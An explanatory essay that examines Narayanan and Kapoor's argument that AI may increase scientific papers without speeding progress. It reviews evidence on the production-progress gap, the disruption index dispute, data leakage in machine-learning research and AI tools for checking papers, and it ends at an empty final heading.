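# Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI may slow science

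## What Narayanan and Kapoor claim, and how slow diffusion fits in

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists at Princeton who study the effects of AI on society. Narayanan is a professor and directs the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor was a doctoral candidate there when the two wrote about science in 2025. They became widely known for *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter and 2024 book about dubious and harmful uses of AI, and have since turned to AI's medium-term future, including its effects on science. They argue that AI can make individual scientists more productive without speeding up science, and that it may even slow science down.

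In *Could AI slow science?* (16 July 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor respond to predictions by AI leaders that the technology will cure cancer, double the human lifespan, colonise space and bring a century of progress in the next decade. For the last of these predictions, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, cite an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Such predictions also mattered in practice in 2025, because the US government was cutting federal funding for science and AI could look like a substitute for a large scientific workforce.

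The July essay is one of four texts by Narayanan and Kapoor that appeared within five months. The earliest is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 15,000-word essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 15 April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually, as opposed to a coming superintelligence. On 30 June they wrote to the offices of Senators Heinrich and Rounds, who had asked for comments on their American Science Acceleration Project. In that letter, *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), they advised against further government incentives for scientists to adopt AI. The essay on science followed two weeks later. On 9 September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restated the general thesis and corrected misreadings of it.

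### Three claims of different strength

The argument about science depends on separating production from progress. Production is the measurable output of research, such as papers, citations and finished analyses. Progress means advances in what people understand or can do. It has no agreed measure, and scientists usually recognise it only later. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, geologists before the theory of plate tectonics tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of extra papers in that tradition would have achieved what the new theory did.

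Metascience is the empirical study of how science works, including how often findings replicate, how funding affects results and how fast fields advance. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on it to describe what they call the production-progress paradox, in which production has grown exponentially while progress has stayed flat or slowed. They suggest assessing any new research tool with this paradox in mind. For example, a literature-review assistant may increase production by saving a researcher time. They observe that evaluations of such tools currently measure only the time saved, not whether the researcher still comes to understand the literature or whether a whole field using the assistant would concentrate on papers that are already famous.

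The four texts contain three different claims. The mildest is that AI's benefits will come slowly. This is the thesis of *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that transformative effects on the economy and society in general will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the median outcome they expect, without giving probabilities. For science, it means that a discovery made with AI will take a long time to change people's lives, not that discoveries will be rare.

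A stronger claim is that AI raises production more than progress. In the letter to the senators, Kapoor and Narayanan say only that higher production "might not translate" into more progress. In July they are firmer, calling AI "likely to worsen the gap", but they add that this may not hold in every scientific field and is "certainly not a foregone conclusion", since reforms could reverse the trend. They make the point more briefly in the September guide, naming research as a domain where competition is so strong that gains from AI feed an arms race instead of producing value for society.

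Narayanan and Kapoor's most ambitious claim is that AI could make scientific progress slower than it would otherwise be. They come closest to stating this as a present fact in the letter, where they write that rapid adoption "may actually be slowing scientific progress". The July essay's title is a question, and they use "could" and "might" when describing the mechanisms. Even so, they judge that AI has on balance been an unhealthy shock to science so far. They also say that AI could help by finding errors in papers, and they end "optimistic that scientific norms and processes will catch up in the long run".

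Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. If AI doubled the number of papers and raised the rate of real advances by a tenth, the gap between production and progress would widen, as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, but science would still speed up. Evidence that AI multiplies papers therefore does little to show a slowdown. To show one, we would need to estimate how fast science would have advanced without AI, which is much harder than counting papers.

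### Why they expect decades

The argument that AI's benefits will come slowly starts from the difference between a technology existing and people benefiting from it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for developing new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for developing products that use them. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require changes to organisations, norms and laws. Slides for a talk by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, present these as four stages, each with its own speed limit.

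| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
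| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, so a firm could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it close to useless for unattended work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) says that the benchmarks his team examined do not distinguish between these cases. When the team measured reliability separately, they found that it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years, while accuracy had risen sharply.

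Adaptation is the slowest stage, and Narayanan and Kapoor use the electrification of factories as their example. Early factories ran on one large steam engine, which drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric generator but changed nothing else gained little. The gains came once owners understood that electric power can go wherever a machine needs it, which let them lay out the whole factory around the production line. This also required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers. Drawing on work by Paul A. David, Narayanan and Kapoor say the gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station.

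Where mistakes have serious consequences, concerns about safety delay adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk. Most of them relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Caution seems justified. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, for example, looked accurate in internal tests, partly because its inputs included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

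Electrification alone cannot show how quickly AI will spread. It needed new machinery and new buildings, while a new AI model reaches hundreds of millions of people as soon as its developer releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their September guide but distinguish deployment from diffusion, which depends on how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. They note that nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on a given day. They make a similar point about an August 2024 survey, in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

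Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a small share of work hours, but the survey is more than two years old. It would be a weak test even if it were recent, because surveys of use measure early adoption, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adaptation will take decades. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that adaptation had not really begun even in software engineering, where coding agents caught on early.

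### Science adopts quickly and checks slowly

Although Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI generally diffuses slowly, their letter to the senators describes adoption in science as already rapid, because researchers who use AI publish more, collect more citations and lead teams sooner. They say more incentives would be "pushing on a string". In their view, science lacks the expertise and institutional support to use the tools rigorously.

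Companies are more likely than scientists to suffer for their mistakes. A company that ships faulty software gets complaints from its customers and may lose them to a competitor. Many shoddy AI products have failed badly in this way, and firms that care about their reputation have learned to go slowly, especially where the stakes are high. The market thus ties the speed of adoption to the quality of the result, at least to a degree. In science, Narayanan and Kapoor say, adoption and quality control are "decoupled", and adoption is much faster. A paper counts towards a career when it appears, reviewers rarely look at its code, and few people have a reason to go back and correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want science to become a market, which they think is worse at rewarding truth, but they do want journals, universities and funders to borrow specific practices from industry, such as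 automated testing of code.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on Duede and colleagues for the speed of adoption. Duede and colleagues found that the number of papers using AI quadrupled across 20 fields between 2012 and 2022, before most researchers had ready access to a language model. Some of that increase reflects the growth of science. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own figure, the total number of papers doubles every 12 years, so it would have grown by nearly 80% over the decade anyway, and the share of papers using AI would have a little more than doubled. That is still fast for a profession, but the count doesn't measure how much those papers depended on AI, which is an objection Narayanan and Kapoor raise against others. They could fairly answer that light use matters more in science, because other researchers may build on a flawed analysis once it is published, while an office worker who tries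 a chatbot twice a year changes very little.

The two halves of Narayanan and Kapoor's position fit together because, in terms of the four stages, individual scientists have gone through early adoption while the institutions around them, such as peer review, training and promotion rules, have barely started to adapt. Late adaptation delayed the benefits of electrifying factories, but in science it may do actual damage, because unchecked work enters the literature in the meantime. Slow diffusion in the ordinary sense matters mainly later, between a discovery and its use. Narayanan gives the example of medical treatments, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

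### Whether the argument reaches future AI

When a user reposted the July essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, the first commenter objected to its framing. The commenter wrote that the essay is presented as a reply to AI leaders but is about "AI that is very much like the LLMs of July 2025", while those leaders are forecasting something very different. One can dispute whether and when such systems will arrive, but pointing out the flaws of present tools does not settle it. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues similarly about the general thesis. Theahura thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will keep gaining abilities until it can do everything a human can.

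Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in other texts. The April essay already describes a world in which AI is "far more advanced than it is today". In the guide, they stress that they do not expect capabilities to stop improving, and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. The limits they have in mind are outside the AI system, in trials, regulations and organisations, so a better system does not remove them. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve AI systems in a loop that speeds itself up. In an August 2026 essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they add that if the remaining obstacles to fully automated research prove easy to resolve, people should expect "dramatic returns" to AI progress.

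This reply works well for the claim that benefits will come slowly, since a clinical trial takes years however capable the AI that designed the drug. It also partly defends the claim about production and progress, because a more capable AI can flood journals even faster as long as careers depend on paper counts. It does less to defend the claim that AI slows progress, because much of that claim rests on the weaknesses of today's tools, which produce code with errors that scientists miss and predictions without explanations. A system that could check its own work and explain its results would remove much of the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor consider whether advances in AI could overcome the lack of explanation and answer "Maybe, but not without radical changes to modeling approaches and technology". They think the AI industry has little incentive to pursue such changes.

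## Why more papers may not mean more progress

Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900. Between 2000 and 2021, the seven largest funders of research and development, including the US, China and Japan, quadrupled their spending. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress has not kept pace with the growth in papers or spending. They call this the production-progress paradox and support it with five lines of evidence, each of which estimates progress in a different way.

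Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) used citation patterns to identify "disruptive" papers and patents, meaning those that displace earlier work instead of building on it. They found that such work makes up a shrinking share of the total, although the number of highly disruptive works has stayed roughly constant. The information scientist Staša Milojević counted unique phrases in paper titles, reasoning that new ideas tend to need new terms. Her count rose until the early 2000s and then stagnated. The technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the scientist Michael Nielsen asked researchers to compare the importance of Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s through the 1980s. In physics, chemistry and medicine, the researchers rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones.

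The economist Matt Clancy looked at how old discoveries are when they win a Nobel Prize. In 1970, 90% of the winning work had appeared in the previous 20 years, but by 2015 only 50% had. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the number of researchers with the results they achieve, both in the whole economy and in particular areas. They measured results by the growth in crop yields, life expectancy and the computing power of chips, and found that each researcher now contributes much less than before.

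### Falling returns or falling progress?

Bloom and colleagues start from a simple identity:

growth rate = number of researchers × productivity per researcher

Suppose an economy grows by a steady 2% a year while the number of researchers rises tenfold. Productivity per researcher must then have fallen to a tenth of its old level, but total progress, measured by growth, hasn't slowed. In absolute terms it has sped up, because 2% of a larger economy is a larger gain. The identity therefore shows that the same growth rate takes more researchers than it used to, which can be true even if progress is constant.

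A constant number of disruptive papers and a constant importance of Nobel-winning discoveries also amount to steady progress that requires more and more resources. Only the figures from Milojević and Clancy point to an actual decline, and both have other possible explanations. A field can advance without changing its vocabulary, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that Nobel Prizes may go to older discoveries simply because people take longer to recognise a discovery as transformative. Faster progress could even cause the delay, since each prize can go to at most three people and a growing number of worthy discoveries would mean a longer wait.

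Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They call the decline relative to inputs "very clear" but say the aggregate trend is less clear. So there is good evidence that production has grown faster than progress, but much weaker evidence that science was slowing down before AI arrived.

### The dispute over the disruption index

Critics have paid most attention to the work on disruption. To calculate the disruption index of a paper, researchers look at later papers, usually those from the following five years, and sort them into three groups. F is the number that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those works. R is the number that cite at least one of those works but not the paper itself. The index is then:

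D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its predecessors, and two cite only the predecessors. The index is then (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value is supposed to mean that the new work has replaced earlier work.

If a paper has no recorded references, B and R are zero, so a single citation gives it a perfect score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from Park, Leahey and Funk's charts, although the papers remained in the analysis. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline for papers almost disappeared. They also checked 100 papers that a similar database listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have some. They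 think the curve falls mostly because databases have become better at recording references.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* by repeating the analysis on their critics' preferred dataset, excluding all papers with zero references. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that about a fifth of the critics' sample was not research. It included 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss, which cite nothing. When a reader raised the critique in a comment on *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they found this reply broadly convincing but that the result should still count as preliminary, which is why they present five lines of evidence.

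Missing references therefore don't seem to explain the whole decline. The objection that the index doesn't measure innovation even when the data are clean is harder to answer. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reanalysed country data from a recent article that used the index. Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive countries in science, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their papers, against 26.9% for China. Larrègue and Gingras suspect that the index partly reflects citation habits in small or poorly funded research systems, such as citing local instead of international work. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that the index can also miss innovation, since it doesn't rate AlphaFold, the AI system for predicting protein structures that led to a Nobel Prize in 2024, as disruptive.

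Some researchers have looked for the decline without using citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. In one, based on the text of US patents, average disruptive potential fell to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. The list is not an independent check, because Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote it and the search for studies was mainly among works that cite their own papers and two related ones. Still, the studies use many methods, so a data error alone is unlikely to explain the decline. Less disruption does not necessarily mean less progress, because work that extends existing knowledge can be valuable too.

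### Too many papers or harder problems?

AI's likely effect depends on why returns have fallen. Narayanan and Kapoor favour explanations in which the growth of production itself slows scientific progress. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

One of these explanations is that scientists can read only a limited number of papers a year. When a field publishes far more than anyone can read, its members rely on the papers everybody already knows. An unusual paper is then likely to go unnoticed, which makes it risky to write one. Narayanan and Kapoor take this argument from Johan Chu and James Evans, who write that "a deluge of new publications entrenches top-cited papers". *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist, describes how Chu and Evans tested this on 90 million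 papers. They measured how well new papers gain citations relative to others, and found that new papers did worse as research activity in a field increased. This is a correlation across fields and over time, and it may have another explanation, because large fields may also be old ones, where famous papers dominate for other reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other explanation is that universities reward what they can count straight away, such as papers and grants. A scientist who spends years on a risky idea may end up with a single paper, or none, while a colleague who makes small additions to a popular topic publishes steadily. Peter Higgs, who won the Nobel Prize in physics, said that modern universities would not have considered him productive enough to hire. Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues found that biomedical researchers concentrate too heavily, and increasingly, on molecules already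 known to be important. The two effects reinforce each other, because scientists who are judged by counts publish more papers, and more papers make it harder for original work to get noticed. AI would strengthen both effects by making papers easier to produce.

The rival view is that discoveries have become harder to make. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews this debate and lists several possible reasons: researchers must absorb more existing knowledge before they can add to it, specialisation makes it difficult to combine ideas from different disciplines, and projects need larger teams and more time.

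Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of easy problems can at best explain part of the slowdown within individual fields. They cite the writer Adam Mastroianni, who collected cases of people declaring a science nearly complete just before a revolution, as happened in physics in the 1890s. They add that better tools bring harder problems within reach, and that new fields such as genetics, computer science and climate science bring easy problems of their own.

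This is a good answer to anyone who thinks science is running out of discoveries, but it doesn't show that opening a new field takes no more work than it used to. Bloom's figures for the whole economy already include the benefits of new fields, and returns fell anyway. The inventory by Wu and colleagues includes studies reporting falling disruptiveness in Japanese woodblock prints, Brazilian forró music and car models. People in those areas don't need to publish papers to get tenure, so at least some of the decline probably comes from the way any field matures. The inventory also includes studies reporting rising disruptiveness in fetal surgery and, after 2014, in AI research, which fits the idea that young fields offer easier discoveries.

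If difficulty is the main cause, AI could help. Castellacci and colleagues point out that it could make existing knowledge easier to search and let small teams do work that used to require large ones. If overproduction is the main cause, the same tools will make the problem worse. Both may well contribute, and no study has yet measured how much each does. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their prediction about AI and overproduction depends on which cause dominates, but their further arguments about errors and lost understanding do not.

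### What AI has done to scientific output

The largest study of AI and scientific careers is by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 applied AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became team leaders 1.37 years earlier.

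These are correlations, and they may partly reflect how Hao and colleagues classify scientists. They count anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user, so prolific scientists have more chances to qualify. AI papers make up 0.75% of the total. If they were distributed at random, a scientist with three papers would have about a 2% chance of counting as a user, and one with 30 papers about a 20% chance. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They say they cannot fully establish causation.

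Hao and colleagues placed papers on a kind of map, with similar subjects close together, and compared equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers. The AI papers covered 4.63% less ground. This is a difference between two groups of papers and doesn't show that science has lost 4.63% of its topics. The study also found that AI use is concentrated where data are plentiful, so AI papers would cluster even if every scientist kept working on the same subject as before. Science would narrow only if AI drew people away from other topics. The reported 22% fall in "engagement" is also a difference between groups. Papers citing the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper, which suggests that more groups are working on a popular result without building on one another's work.

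Most of this evidence also predates language models. The AI in these papers is largely older machine learning, such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks. Hao and colleagues call their results for the period since 2023 preliminary.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the newer tools using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three repositories between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had a language model rewrite older abstracts and looked for its typical word choices in new ones. They then compared each author's output before and after the first sign of AI use, with similar authors who showed no such sign as a control group. Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on the biology server bioRxiv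 and 59.8% on the social science server SSRN. The gains were largest among authors with Asian names, many of whom probably write in English as a second language.

This comparison is fairer than one between different scientists, and it gives a much smaller effect than the threefold difference in Hao and colleagues' data, though the tools also differed. It still does not establish causation, because authors count as AI users from the date of a paper, so a busy period that began for other reasons could look like an effect of AI. The models also dated from 2023 and early 2024 and were far weaker than today's.

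Kusumegi and colleagues found evidence both for and against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about attention. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for AI-assisted papers. Editors and reviewers are therefore losing a rough signal of quality as submissions rise, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers and editors may rely more on an author's reputation instead. That would favour established researchers, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. However, authors who adopted AI began to cite slightly newer and less-cited work. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing also shifted towards newer and less-cited papers, compared with those who came through Google. These shifts are small, but they go against Narayanan and Kapoor's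 expectation that AI search will concentrate attention on famous papers.

Papers need not become less original as their number grows. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared about 698,000 papers that used AI in their research with 430,000 that did not, all from 2004 to 2024. After adjusting for field, year and team size, they found that AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of references. AI papers were also 5.0 points more likely to introduce a phrase that later papers reused, and 9.6 points more likely to be among the most cited over ten years.

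The result for references is weaker than it looks. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a biologist who applies an image-recognition program has to cite both biology and computer science, which makes the combination unusual almost automatically. New phrases are a better sign of new ideas. On that measure, papers that adapted a model to a particular scientific problem had an advantage of 10.2 points, while those that applied an existing model had an advantage of only 2.3. These results are also correlations, and the study covers AI as a research method, not as a writing aid. It therefore provides little evidence about a surge in machine-written papers, but it is evidence against the idea that research done with AI is generally unoriginal.

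*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models are already narrowing science by looking for a break in trends after 2022 in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had been shrinking since 2015, and the decline slowed slightly after 2021. Health and life sciences seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of that effect disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles. The number of papers grew faster after 2022 in computer science and physics. So far, AI seems to have increased the number of papers without visibly narrowing what scientists write about. The study analysed vocabulary, so it doesn't measure the papers' quality.

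The growing number of papers is straining both arXiv and journals. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), a piece in *Science*, describes how publishing is becoming slower and more expensive because people need to check AI-generated papers.

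### Changing what scientists are rewarded for

Narayanan and Kapoor want to change the reasons scientists write so many papers, which a cap on submissions would not do. They address their proposals to universities, journals, funders and governments. They expect little from appeals to individual scientists, who are responding sensibly to the system they work in. Their main suggestion is that only work that is hard to automate, such as new theories, should count towards a scientist's career. Funders would have to change what they pay for at the same time.

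Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier attempts to end "publish or perish" have failed, partly because scientists soon learn to game any new measure. They also acknowledge that real progress becomes visible too late to help a committee that must decide on a job this year. They hope AI will force a change by making papers so easy to produce that committees learn very little from counting them. Some AI researchers already put their names to nearly 100 papers a year. Committees would have to keep revising Narayanan and Kapoor's own criterion, though, because what is hard to automate will change as AI improves.

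They also call for more spending on metascience, which receives a fraction of a percent of science funding. Research on the slowdown gets only a small part of that. They want better accounts of what progress is and what is holding it back, and tests of whether proposed reforms work. Such research could also help settle whether overproduction or difficulty contributes more to the slowdown. For example, funders could stop counting papers in some grant competitions but not others, then compare what the winners have achieved ten years later.

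## Errors in AI-based research and the loss of human understanding

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI fills the literature with errors, so other scientists waste time building on flawed work. They add that AI may supply answers without the understanding people used to gain by working them out.

### How data leakage works

Researchers normally measure how well a model predicts something by training it on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. The test is only informative if the model has not already seen the answers. Data leakage is an error that gives the model information it should not have, which makes it look more accurate than it is.

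Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. In the simplest cases, researchers fail to keep the training and test data separate, for example because the same record appears in both. Sometimes the model uses information that reveals the answer. In one study, researchers predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients were taking drugs for it, and the sepsis tool that relied on antibiotic prescriptions had a similar flaw. Leakage also occurs when the test doesn't match the scientific claim, as when researchers claim to predict gene mutations in new patients but test the model on patients whose data was used to train it.

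Kapoor and Narayanan looked for such errors in research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple statistical method in which the predicted risk steadily rises or falls with each factor, such as national income. Several papers then reported that machine-learning methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four contained errors, the same four that claimed machine learning was superior.

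In one of them, a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, over 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. To fill the gaps, the researchers ran a program on the training and test data together. The program used the outcome of each test case, war or peace, and the patterns that linked war to other variables in the training data, so it gave each case values typical of its outcome. When the researchers tested their model, it mostly had to recognise patterns that the program had put there.

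For example, war and peace cases in the original data overlapped considerably in how much countries relied on agricultural exports, but the filled-in values separated the two groups completely. A random forest can learn that peaceful cases fall within a narrow band of values, but logistic regression can't, so the leak helped machine learning more.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused data that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in. Kapoor and Narayanan's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives the scores before and after correction. The scores measure how often a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen war case than to a randomly chosen peace case. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

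| Paper | Machine learning, reported | Machine learning, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Where a paper compared several logistic regression models, the table shows the one that did best after correction. The fourth flawed paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, used variables such as a war's estimated length, which has a value only if a war occurred. After correction, none of its models beat the rule that each country will be at war this year if it was at war last year.

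The corrected scores show that leakage produced nearly all of machine learning's apparent advantage. They are not good estimates of how predictable civil wars are, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't endorse testing a model on data that are 95% missing. The flawed papers were the ones with exciting results, which is probably not a coincidence. Leakage usually makes a model look better, so journals that prefer to publish improvements will tend to select papers with leakage.

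### How common are such errors?

Kapoor and Narayanan also keep a survey of similar failures on a Princeton University web page with the same title as the preprint. The survey lists 648 affected papers in 30 fields and is the basis for the July essay's figure of "over 600 papers." They last updated it in May 2024.

To compile the list, Kapoor and Narayanan collected 41 papers that report such errors in particular fields. The list therefore omits fields where nobody has looked for errors, or where someone looked and found none. They call the total a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews examined only the text of papers, not the code.

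For the same reason, the list can't give an error rate for all AI-based science. Twenty of the 41 papers state how many studies they examined, and the share with errors ranges from 15% in a review of brain imaging to 100% in two small reviews. In 11 of the 20, more than half of the studies had errors. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 papers. In their July essay, Narayanan and Kapoor raise the possibility that most AI-based research is flawed in many fields. These figures are consistent with that but don't establish it. The errors also come from studies that used traditional machine learning. For generative AI, Narayanan and Kapoor say only that they "suspect" widespread errors.

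Early in the pandemic, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts and colleagues, 2020) reviewed papers that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 2,212 studies found, 415 passed an initial screening and 62 passed a further quality check. Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed* reports that none of the 62 models was of potential clinical use. One could do little more than tell children from adults, which correlates with having the disease because children are much less likely to catch it. According to VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis*, many datasets also contained images duplicated from other datasets.

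Narayanan and Kapoor summarise this as more than 400 papers that produced no clinically useful tool. Roberts and colleagues reached that verdict only on the 62 best papers, but the other 353 had already failed the quality check. Scientists wrote these papers in a hurry during an emergency, so the papers are probably worse than average. Leakage was only part of the problem, since the Princeton list includes just 16 of the 62.

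### Why errors last

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found the civil war errors by reading the papers. Reviewers seldom check code, and journals often don't require authors to provide it. Muchlinski and colleagues had released revised code in response to two published critiques of their paper, but the leak remained. One of the critics was Wang, whose own analysis also contained the leak.

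Other researchers often can't get the data they need to check a paper. For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak asked for the data behind 1,792 biomedical papers from January 2019 whose authors had promised to share it on request. As metaresearch.nl's *Promised Data Unavailable?* notes, 93% refused or did not reply, and only 123 sent what they had promised. The problem persists. In July 2026, Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* covered a *PLOS Medicine* article that called most journals' monitoring of data sharing "almost non-existent".

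Scientists also gain little from correcting the record, and papers that fail to replicate are cited more often than those that replicate. Even simple errors can spread widely under these conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2016 study that found Excel errors in one in five genetics papers. The program had, for example, changed the gene name Septin 2 to the date 2 September.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill out a "model info sheet" with 21 questions about possible leakage, such as why each variable is legitimate. They tried the sheets on the four civil war papers and found that the questions would have exposed every leak. But the sheets depend on honest and competent answers, and reviewers who know little about machine learning could still miss subtle errors.

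### Can AI find the errors?

Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects, Black Spatula and YesNoError, that use AI to look for flaws in papers. They also helped develop *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether AI agents can rerun published research. Its 270 tasks are based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. An agent receives a paper's code and data, must get the code running, and then answers questions about the results. At the hardest level, it gets no instructions beyond the "readme" file that came with the code.

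In 2024 the best agent solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 35.6% of the tasks at the hardest level and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 26.7%. By June 2026 the test had become too easy. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that the top agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the hardest level, and the next four each solved 97.4%. Leading agents did about as well on new tasks from fields such as physics and engineering.

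Better models are only part of the reason. GPT-5 itself scored 84.6% in 2026, on the corrected tasks and with better software for running commands and editing files. In the original test, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 tasks with errors, such as wrong answers in the key, and 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut. They found these problems by studying the records of capable agents, partly with the help of language models, so in this case AI helped its users correct a piece of research.

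AI can also save people time. In a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people reproduced results about twice as fast with an AI agent. Every session with AI finished within the three-hour limit, but a fifth of those without it did not.

However, rerunning code doesn't show that the analysis is right. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran the flawed analysis by Muchlinski and colleagues, they got a score of 0.95, almost the same as the published 0.94. An agent that did the same would have confirmed a false result. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) also points out that the tasks are biased because they come from papers whose code had already been shown to run. And no agent can rerun a study if its authors don't share the data.

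The best example of AI helping people find a deep error comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Alessandro Masullo published a 940-page claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. They found 293 false statements and showed that the argument relied on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Few journals could review a proof this thoroughly. But mathematicians have an exact standard for a valid step, whereas judging whether a variable reveals the outcome that a civil war model is meant to predict takes knowledge of the subject.

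### Accurate predictions from a false theory

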